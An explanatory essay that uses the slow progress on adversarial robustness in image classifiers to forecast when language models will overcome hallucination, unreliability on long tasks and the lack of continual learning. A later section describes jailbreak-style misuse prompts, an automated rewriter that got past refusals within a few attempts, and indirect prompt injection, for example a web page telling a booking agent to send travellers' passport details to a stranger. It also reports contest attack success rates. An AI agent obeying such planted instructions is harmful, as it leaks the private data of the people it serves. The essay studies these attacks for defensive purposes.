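# Adversarial robustness as a precedent for forecasting hallucination, long-task reliability and continual learning in AI

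## What is being forecast, and why look to adversarial robustness?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to fool it. Image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, still largely lack it, although researchers described the weakness in 2013 and thousands of papers have followed. This history is relevant to a dispute about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, fail unpredictably on long tasks, and keep no lasting skill from the work they do after release. Some forecasters think these are engineering problems that will be solved within a few years, while others see signs of a deeper limit.

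The sharpest disagreement is about learning after release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that there was "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two. He reasoned that models already learn from the text they are given, and that giving them more text at once is an engineering problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, expected a satisfying solution during 2026. It also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

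Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is much less hopeful. In an October 2025 interview excerpted by Willison (2025), he said that AI agents lack too many things, including continual learning, and that the work would take about a decade. Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, from the following month, lists both continual learning and reliability as basic science problems on which language models have made no progress. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Yet Sutton also calls the loss of old skills during new training "totally curable", so he objects to the present kind of model and its makers' methods but hardly doubts that a cure is possible.

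Patel partly agrees with both camps, because he thinks the missing abilities are really missing but that automated research will supply them. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

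### The three gaps

A gap is something AI systems do markedly worse than a stated standard, usually competent human performance.

Hallucination is the best known of the three problems. A language model hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. For example, a student asks a chatbot for three articles on medieval bridge tolls, and it lists two real ones and a third that does not exist, complete with an author, a journal and page numbers. The chatbot could have listed only the two real articles. Researchers call this option abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

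Reliability on long tasks concerns whether a model can finish a job of many steps every time. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to book travel for forty people. The agent can search for flights, read a calendar and fill in a form, but on the thirtieth booking it takes a date from the wrong column, so the hotel, train and return flight are wrong too. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 50% or 80%. Consistency is a separate matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The more accurate models still gave different results from run to run, did worse when the experimenters reworded a request, and often could not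 predict whether they would succeed. This finding is less bleak than Bouchard's "no progress" and dates from February, before the models of late 2026, but it shows that a model's average score can rise much faster than its reliability.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without loss of earlier skills. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues similarly define it as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Patel's video editors, for example, learn his tastes and his audience's over their first six months and become far more useful than they were on the first day. Patel told Amodei that a language model asked to choose the best clips from a transcript does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and that he has no way to coach it up to nine. Developers freeze a model's weights,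 the numbers that hold what it has learned, when they release it. If they train it further on new material alone, the new learning tends to overwrite the old. Researchers first observed this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, more than 35 years ago.

### Inside view and outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. About a year in, he asked everyone to estimate how much longer the draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked a colleague who knew the history of such projects how other teams had fared from the same stage. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though he had just written down an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

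Each person first estimated from the inside view, reasoning from the details of the book, its authors and the chapters already written. The colleague's second answer took the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had drawn this distinction in their work on prediction, and the two labels came later. The similar cases form a reference class, and their outcomes give a starting probability that the forecaster can adjust for whatever is special about the current case.

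Amodei's argument about longer texts is an inside view, since he identifies a mechanism and what engineers must do to extend it. When asked how long it would take an AI to match a human editor with six months on the job, he gave roughly even odds of one to three years and at least a 95% chance of it happening within ten. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is consistent with that 95% figure. The two disagree about the next few years, the period over which forecasts based on detailed knowledge of a project have been least reliable.

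In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI took an outside view of robustness, arguing that a solution within the next decade seemed unlikely given the limited progress of the past one. It estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved after, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. FAR.AI acknowledged that these numbers are subjective, but readers can see the reasoning behind them and dispute it.

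Forecasts in artificial intelligence have overrun too. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s many speech researchers, himself included, thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and they went on saying so for decades. In a collection of his public predictions, Bill Gates variously expected speech recognition to be mainstream by 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015. The specialists were wrong year after year, even though they had the best inside view. Their expectations came true nearly thirty years later, through a completely different technology. Anyone who had concluded from the missed dates that machines would never hold a conversation would have made a more lasting mistake.

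The outside view is also easy to apply badly. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptic's essay from late 2025, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for human-level AI from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The essay calculates that, at that pace, the date will have slipped to 2057 by 2033. It rightly calls this reasoning ridiculous, because a series of slipping dates doesn't show why they slipped. A useful reference class contains cases that resemble the present one in whatever made them fast or slow, and choosing one is most of the difficulty.

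A post on the same forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, suggests forecasting continual learning, reasoning and the other missing abilities separately, instead of forecasting human-level AI as one event. Forecasters would start by looking at how long researchers have already worked on each ability. This is a sensible first step and makes the forecasts easier to check. The post predicts that it would also lengthen most people's timelines, but it might not, since some abilities that looked just as distant have arrived quickly.

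### What would count as closed

A gap is closed when performance meets a threshold fixed in advance. A forecast without such a threshold is hardly worth making, because people can disagree about whether it came true. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that artificial general intelligence may have arrived or become imminent. By some older definitions it had arrived years before, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and by others the systems still lack essential faculties. Critics and supporters can likewise each claim to have been right about Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months. He later said that this had come true inside Anthropic and several other companies and, when pressed, that it held on many teams but not everywhere.

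Three thresholds come up repeatedly. The loosest is good average performance, where the system gets most ordinary cases right. The next is human parity, where it does at least as well as a competent person on the same cases. The strictest is almost no failures on any input, including inputs designed to cause them.

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy installs a model to read handwritten prescriptions. The model misreads 40 of 10,000 ordinary slips, so its accuracy is 99.6%, above the 99% the pharmacy required. The pharmacists misread 80 of the same slips, so the model also surpasses human performance. Someone then obtains a copy of the model and uses a computer to search for small pen strokes that change its reading. The search finds one for 9,000 of the slips. Each is a faint mark that no pharmacist would notice, but it makes the model read, for example, 10 milligrams as 100. Under attack,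 the model reads at most 10% of the slips correctly. It can still do well on ordinary slips because strokes of exactly the wrong shape almost never occur by accident. If one ordinary slip in ten million carried such a mark, a test on 10,000 slips would have about one chance in a thousand of including one.

Real systems can also perform very well in general and still fail against an adversary. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. Even the strictest standard of robustness allows some minor failures. FAR.AI would call robustness solved once nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if a swindler could still talk it into giving up 10% more in a trade.

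The right threshold depends on the use. A chatbot that helps with crossword clues needs only good average accuracy, whereas one that advises on drug doses needs to meet a standard close to the strictest. Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is "nearly solved" could therefore remain even if everyone agreed on the error rate.

Closing a gap also differs from working around it, which can make the gap stop mattering for some use but leaves the underlying weakness in place. A law firm can have a clerk check every citation, and a company can cut a long job into short ones and inspect each result. For continual learning, developers let a model keep notes in a database or read a great deal of background before it starts. Amodei observes that a coding agent takes in a whole codebase this way and so skips the months a new employee would spend getting to know it. He expects AI companies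 to earn trillions of dollars even if nobody solves continual learning. Patel answers that code is unusual because programmers have already written down most of what a newcomer needs, and few other jobs leave such a record. Keeping a record also meets only half of the definition. The essay *Continual Learning* by chrhenning separates storing experiences from learning from them, which means refining what the system knows and applying it to new tasks. A forecast that a gap will close can therefore be wrong even in a year when AI companies do very well.

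### The pessimist's precedent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, uses a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. The attacker computes which tiny change to the pixels would push the model most towards an error, applies it, and repeats. The resulting picture looks like the same cat to a person, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

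Carlini says that no one in the real world is going to trick an image classifier into labelling a cat as guacamole. The example matters to forecasters because the problem was not neglected. Researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers on it in ten years and, in his judgement, still made very limited progress on something any five-year-old can do.

A poorly defined task cannot explain the slow progress either. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which the attacker had to make a model mislabel an image by altering it within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 of the brightness scale for each pixel. The score was robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly after such alterations. Carlini says he can establish within two days whether a new defence works. Yet Rando and colleagues call even this "toy" version "largely unsolved to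 this day".

Other abilities improved quickly. In 2023, by Patel's account, a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers; by 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem. FAR.AI noted in 2023 that people working on AI safety had often assumed robustness would arise on its own as systems became more capable and general. Lambert hopes continual learning will arise in the same way, which is a good reason to take the precedent of robustness seriously.

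The comparison also calls for caution, because a pessimist looking for a stubborn problem will pick the most stubborn one available. Carlini allows that adversarial robustness may have been too hard as posed, since the attacker has full access to the model and can choose pixels freely. He advised researchers who study whether AI systems behave as intended to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial-example problem: "Because if it is, you're going to lose." The student with the missing article and the office manager with forty travellers face no attacker. It is harder to say whether their problems still contain the adversarial-example problem, because that depends on what kept image classifiers fragile for so long.

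## How far has adversarial robustness come since 2013?

An ordinary image classifier gets almost nothing right when an attacker can alter each picture slightly. The best-defended classifiers now get about three pictures in four right on the standard test. Nearly all of this progress has come from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method in 2014, and in 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that most researchers still use.

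### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that it makes few errors on the training images as they are. Adversarial training adjusts them so that it makes few errors on the most damaging version of each image that an attacker could produce within a set limit. Researchers write the goal like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_{\infty}\le 8/255\}$$

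Here $x$ is an image, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and $y$ is its correct label, such as "cat". The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of small changes, one for each value in $x$, so $x+\delta$ is the altered image. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The symbol $\|\delta\|_{\infty}$ means the size of the largest change in the list, so the condition on the right limits each change to at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range.

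The classifier $f$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible label for the altered image. The loss $L$ is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and "max" selects the allowed perturbation with the highest penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this penalty over pairs of images and labels from $\mathcal{D}$, the population of all pictures the model should handle. The training set stands in for that population. The "min" on the far left means that the developer tries to find the weights that make this average as low as possible.

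Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a 95% probability of being a cat. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.05, so ordinary training has little left to improve on this photograph. But a perturbation within the limit may cut the probability to 2%, which raises the penalty to 3.9. Adversarial training adjusts the classifier to reduce this higher penalty.

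Nobody can try every allowed perturbation, because even a tiny picture has thousands of values to change. Developers instead search for a damaging one, using the same kind of repeated small steps that made a classifier label Carlini's tabby cat as guacamole. They start from a small random change, choose each step to raise the loss, and pull back any value that exceeds the limit. After about ten steps they have a damaging picture, though not necessarily the worst one. They then adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to give this picture its original label, and move on to the next batch. They have to search again each time, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

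Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step search for adversarial examples makes each round of training take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that, as training continues, a model's robustness on new images can get worse while its loss on the training images is still falling.

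### The record on CIFAR-10

Researchers have tracked adversarial robustness most closely on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks defended models by their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images under the 8/255 limit. Its organisers test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower the model's score if someone later finds a stronger attack against it.

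The table lists the records that have held up. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, and the rest come from RobustBench. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the same images, unaltered.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
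| 2017 | Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better variation of the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million artificial images, modified network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | 93.68% | 73.71% |
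| 2025 | A vision transformer with much longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 22 percentage points in the four years to 2021 and by about 8 in the four years after that. Between these gains, it did not move for roughly two years, which forecasters in a 2021 contest had not expected. Progress resumed when researchers began training on large numbers of artificial images from diffusion models, which power many image generators.

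Gaining a few points now takes a lot of computation, as the latest gain also shows. Wu and colleagues first trained a mid-sized transformer, a type of network better known from language models, and reached 71.31%. They then trained a larger one for five times as many passes, which raised the score by 3.7 points. By their reported training speeds, this took about 16 times as long on the same hardware.

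No later result appears to have beaten 74.97%. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues published a new way to use diffusion models. Their best score was 72.03%, although they did not try the method on a network as large as Wu and colleagues' best. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a 2024 method called MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, but that is its AutoAttack score, and a stronger attack has since lowered it to 73.10%. A 2021 entry that would otherwise have held the record for three years fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

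Robust models are also still worse at classifying unaltered images. The best undefended classifiers label 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Bunzel found that the ten most robust models on the leaderboard average 5.85 points less. Wu and colleagues' model does better than those ten, but it still misclassifies more than eight times as many unaltered images as the best undefended classifier.

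CIFAR-10 is an easy test by modern standards, and results are worse on harder ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Wu and colleagues' best model had 44.07% accuracy under the same limit. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs, researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255. The best accuracy there by early 2025 was about 71%, from a model with a billion weights trained on about five billion examples.

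### Would more scale finish the job?

Larger networks, more images and longer training had all helped, so enough of them together might have closed the gap. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial images. They also used seven generator settings to vary the quality of the images, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). An FID of 0 would mean that the artificial images were statistically identical to real ones. Theirs ranged from 35.5, which is poor, down to 1.65.

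They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. With perfect images it takes this form:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of training images. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but $E$ stays the same however large either becomes. The full formula multiplies both $B$ and $E$ by a power of (1 + FID), so poor images, which have a higher FID, raise the floor and increase the amount of data needed to shrink the second term to a given size.

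The law worked well within the range Bartoldson and colleagues could test. It predicted the losses of models trained on two sets of images they had left out of the fitting. It also implied that the previous record holders had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size with the same amount of computation and beat the old model by about a percentage point. With more computation, they reached the 73.71% in the table.

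At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, thousands of times what their record model had needed, the law predicts a loss of 0.53 even with perfect images, and 0.48 of that is the constant $E$. Accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. That is about a billion times the compute of their record model, which reached 74% with a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

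The exact figure of 10<sup>30</sup> is not very reliable, because it extends the curve nine powers of ten beyond the data. The curve is also nearly flat close to the target, so an error of a point or two in the estimate of human performance would change the answer enormously. And the law describes only one family of networks trained in one way. Wu and colleagues passed 73.71% with another family, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and designs to help. It is much safer to conclude, as Bartoldson and colleagues also do, that making the existing method bigger is a hopeless way to reach human performance on pictures 32 pixels wide.

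### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to explain why accuracy under attack plateaus below 100% by examining the altered images that their best model misclassified, which were 2,629 of the 10,000 in the test set. They asked three people and GPT-4 to give each image one of the ten labels and to say whether their confidence was low or high.

The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack had changed them so much that too few of the four viewers could still identify the original object. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the viewers made the same wrong choice because the picture now seemed to show another kind of animal or vehicle, while the rest showed nothing clearly.

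If the three people had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%. The often repeated figure of 10% comes from this human error rate. It is higher than the 7.3% of images the researchers classed as invalid because people also make ordinary mistakes on tiny, blurred pictures.

The study used only three viewers, all from the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The comparison also favours people, because the attacker designed the images to fool the model, not the viewers. The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but two rough estimates can agree by chance.

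Part of the test was impossible because some of its images were invalid. A forecaster in 2018 who defined closing the gap as 95% robust accuracy would have set a threshold that the human viewers could not meet either. The invalid images account for a little over a quarter of the record model's errors (727 out of 2,629), but not for its gap with people. Removing them raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the model is about 17 points behind on either version.

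### The problem moves to language models

Language models have the same weakness in a less clearly defined form. Some attackers write misuse prompts, which are requests worded to get help that the developer has forbidden the model to give, such as advice on committing a crime. Others use what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to read while it works for somebody else. For example, an agent booking hotels might come across a page with an instruction to send the travellers' passport details to a stranger.

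These cases have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, explains that adversarial training requires developers to know which alterations to train against, and nobody can list all the ways to reword a request. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know about until someone finds new ones.

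Pretraining larger models on more text has improved most abilities of language models, but it has improved robustness much less. Zaremba and colleagues judge that pretraining at larger scale, without adversarial training, has brought "limited (if any)" improvement, and they mention tests on which models with more pretraining did worse. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several families of models against several kinds of attack and found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but they used more computation to get the same benefit. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained an advantage at every model size in the study. That advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers thought it might eventually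 reverse.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on size. It measured how much computation an attacker needs to get harmful answers from small open models, and compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest of which has 14 times as many weights as the smallest. The attack that used the most computation needed about 20 times as much to succeed half the time on the largest version as on the smallest. Much of that increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a bigger model. The attack that used the least computation needed only 2.8 times as much on the largest version, and within ten attempts it still succeeded on 94% of the harmful requests, compared with 99% for the smallest version.

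### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer seemed to help against adversarial attacks. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks.

In the simplest experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any given strength of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in web pages that a model was reading to answer a question. The instructions were only to print a single telltale word, so they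 may have been easier to resist than a real attack.

This is a different kind of progress from anything in the CIFAR-10 table. The developers did not have to foresee the attack, and longer reasoning also makes models better at ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training makes image classifiers worse at classifying ordinary images.

The benefit of longer reasoning largely disappeared on misuse prompts. Zaremba and colleagues had another language model rewrite forbidden requests, learning from each refusal, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned. They attributed this more to unclear rules than to weak defences. For example, a helpful answer to a rewritten request for general information about online privacy may break no rule, even if it would also be of some use to a criminal. Human judges often disagreed about such answers. As with the horse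 that no longer looked like a horse, some of the recorded failures may not be failures.

More reasoning made o1-preview harder for human attackers to break, but it remained far from immune. Forty experienced testers tried to make the model break its rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between barely differed, at 15.6 to 16.8. The testers' successful prompts also carried over less well to models that reasoned for longer, working 19% of the time at the highest level and 36% at the lowest.

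Later studies have narrowed the claim. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) identifies settings in which longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack, partly because attackers can target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues had already noticed that attacks tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for much longer than was usual for a task. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training, and reports this pattern across several models and types of attack. If that is right, longer reasoning can supplement adversarial training, which is older and more compute-intensive, but cannot replace it.

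### How language models stood in 2026

The security company Gray Swan works with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several large developers to run public contests that test leading models against planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by Gray Swan and its collaborators, reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models that were using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. The attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and at least once against every model. Their success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

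More capable models were only slightly more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the contest but had the worst record, which fits the earlier evidence that general ability does not automatically make a model robust. The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models suggests that developers' choices matter a lot. All these models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

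Gray Swan and its partners have kept repeating the exercise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. Reflection and other developers were also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for planted instructions that work against agents as companies actually deploy them. Their sponsorship suggests that they expect attackers to find more weaknesses.

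Ehghaghi and colleagues report 2026 figures for misuse prompts on small open models, which are much weaker than the models in the contests. They tested two versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, one of which had received additional safety training, on 200 harmful requests. Attackers had ten attempts at each request, and another language model judged whether they had succeeded. The safety training cut the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75%, but testing only that attack would have overstated the benefit. The success rate of the attack that used the fewest resources fell only from 86% to 83%, and that of the attack that used the most rose from 36% to 67%.

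### Average attempts and determined attackers

The contest's 0.5% and the CIFAR-10 record measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that language models are far ahead of image classifiers. A classifier fails on a picture if any attack on it works, so a robust accuracy of 75% means that the attacker tried hard on every picture and failed on three quarters of them. The 0.5% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. If contestants spread their attempts evenly over the 13 models, they beat the most resistant one about a hundred times.

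An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works passes 50% after 8 attempts and 90% after 26. At 0.5% per attempt, it passes 50% after 139 attempts and 90% after 460. At that lower rate, someone who sends a company's email agent 500 messages with planted instructions has a 92% chance that at least one works.

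Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are could be too high or too low. If most of the successes came from a few badly protected scenarios, an attacker targeting a well protected one might fail thousands of times. But the contestants include beginners, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. An attack that works once may also work again on the same model or on others.

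A lower average success rate therefore still helps, because it raises the cost of each successful attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should judge themselves by this cost, as cipher designers have long done, and aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. By that measure, a model that resists 99.5% of attempts may be secure enough against someone trying to cheat a shop out of a small refund, but not to guard a bank's customer records, which would easily justify several hundred attempts by an attacker who could automate most of the work.

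## Why did adversarial robustness resist for so long?

Adversarial robustness differed from most machine learning problems in several ways, so it is hard to say what held it back. Seven features are plausible causes: a worst-case target, an adapting opponent, unreliable measurement, small gains from scale, a trade-off with ordinary performance, an unclear standard of success and weak commercial demand. Some may have mattered little. Forecasters who want to compare another gap with robustness need to know which features mattered and how to check whether the other gap shares them.

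### Worst-case target

Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if even one attack on it succeeds, so a model can become much safer on average without its robust accuracy improving at all.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a frog and 99.9% of the slightly altered versions of it. A tester who tries 100 of these versions at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no error, since 0.999<sup>100</sup> is 0.905. An attacker who guessed at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average. But attackers with access to the model search step by step for a damaging change, and against an undefended model this almost always works. If the same is true of every picture in the test set, the classifier scores 99.9% against random alterations and close to 0% against the attacker.

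The developers then improve the classifier until 99.95% of the altered versions are safe. Its error rate on random alterations halves, but its robust accuracy stays at 0% as long as the attacker can find one version that works for each picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, and even if the attacker could only raise or lower each one by the full 8/255, the picture would have 2<sup>3072</sup> altered versions. The unsafe 0.05% of that is a number with more than 900 digits.

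Similarly, the undefended classifier on RobustBench falls from about 95% accuracy to 0% under attack. The network, pictures and labels are the same in both tests, so the stricter standard accounts for the whole difference. The Go program KataGo is an even more telling case. FAR.AI's researchers explain in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that they chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Go programs are built to resist an opponent, and they look ahead before they move. The attack still worked when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play.

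In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that worst-case testing is useful even to people who do not expect an attacker, because if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance will not either. This is a good reason to trust a system that passes, but a system that fails may still be reliable in ordinary use, since the failures an attacker finds may almost never happen by accident.

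To tell whether the target for another gap is an average or a worst case, a forecaster can estimate how the score would change if developers removed half of the failures at random. The target is an average if about half of the gap would close, and a worst case if the score would hardly change. With a worst-case target, years of real improvement may not show up in the score.

### Adapting opponent

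Suppose 100 wordings can get a shop's chatbot to grant an undeserved refund, and the developer blocks 90 of them. If customers used these wordings only by accident, and each equally often, the shop's losses would fall by 90%. But fraudsters who share what works will soon use only the remaining ten, and losses will climb back towards their old level.

In image classification, the people trying to break defences have mostly been other researchers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but without a mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of the defences completely and one partly, and published their results about three months before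 the conference. These seven defences had made damaging alterations harder to find but had not eliminated them. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. But attackers' ingenuity did not make the image problem harder. Once a classifier is trained and the limit on changes is set at 8/255, each image either has an altered version within that limit that fools the classifier or does not. Cleverer attackers find more of these versions but cannot create them, so the scores fell because earlier tests had overestimated robustness.

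A deployed language model faces a real opponent, who can switch to a different kind of attack and isn't bound by any limit. A fix can therefore lose its value over time, as in the refund example.

Records of failures in the months after a fix are the best evidence on whether another gap also involves an opponent. If it does, failures shift towards whatever the fix missed, and the failure rate gradually rises again. The rate should stay near its lower level if there is no opponent.

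### Unreliable measurement

Researchers cannot build on good ideas if they cannot tell them from bad ones. A defence that seems to work attracts follow-up papers, and if the original test was too weak, everyone who builds on the defence loses time.

The field knew about this problem and tried to fix it by testing defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Almost no new defences had faced one before publication in 2017, but about a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, choosing only one wherever several relied on the same idea. They defeated all 13, most of which turned out to add no robustness. The creators of 12 agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth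 did not reply.

The 13 defences were not a random sample, but if they had been, breaking all of them would have been less than 5% likely unless at least 79% of such defences were faulty. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. Their result is remarkable because they needed no new tools. The defenders could have run the same attacks themselves, and most had tried to run something similar.

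A list of warning signs did not solve the problem either. Athalye and his co-authors had listed five signs of a faulty test, cautioning that the list might not cover every case. Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the absence of these signs did not establish that a defence was sound. Carlini's talk describes a later defence, from a top computer security conference, whose own evaluation code showed the model becoming more accurate under attack. That result should have raised doubts about the test. When Carlini changed one character of the code, accuracy fell to 5%.

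Bad measurement wasted a lot of work, but it is less clear that it delayed a solution by many years. After AutoAttack came out in 2020, it became much harder to publish an inflated score without anyone noticing. If bad measurement had been the main obstacle, progress should then have sped up. Instead, Carlini's chart shows roughly steady gains until 2020 and a plateau afterwards. Better measurement plainly did not lead to a burst of good ideas, though the easy gains may have run out by then.

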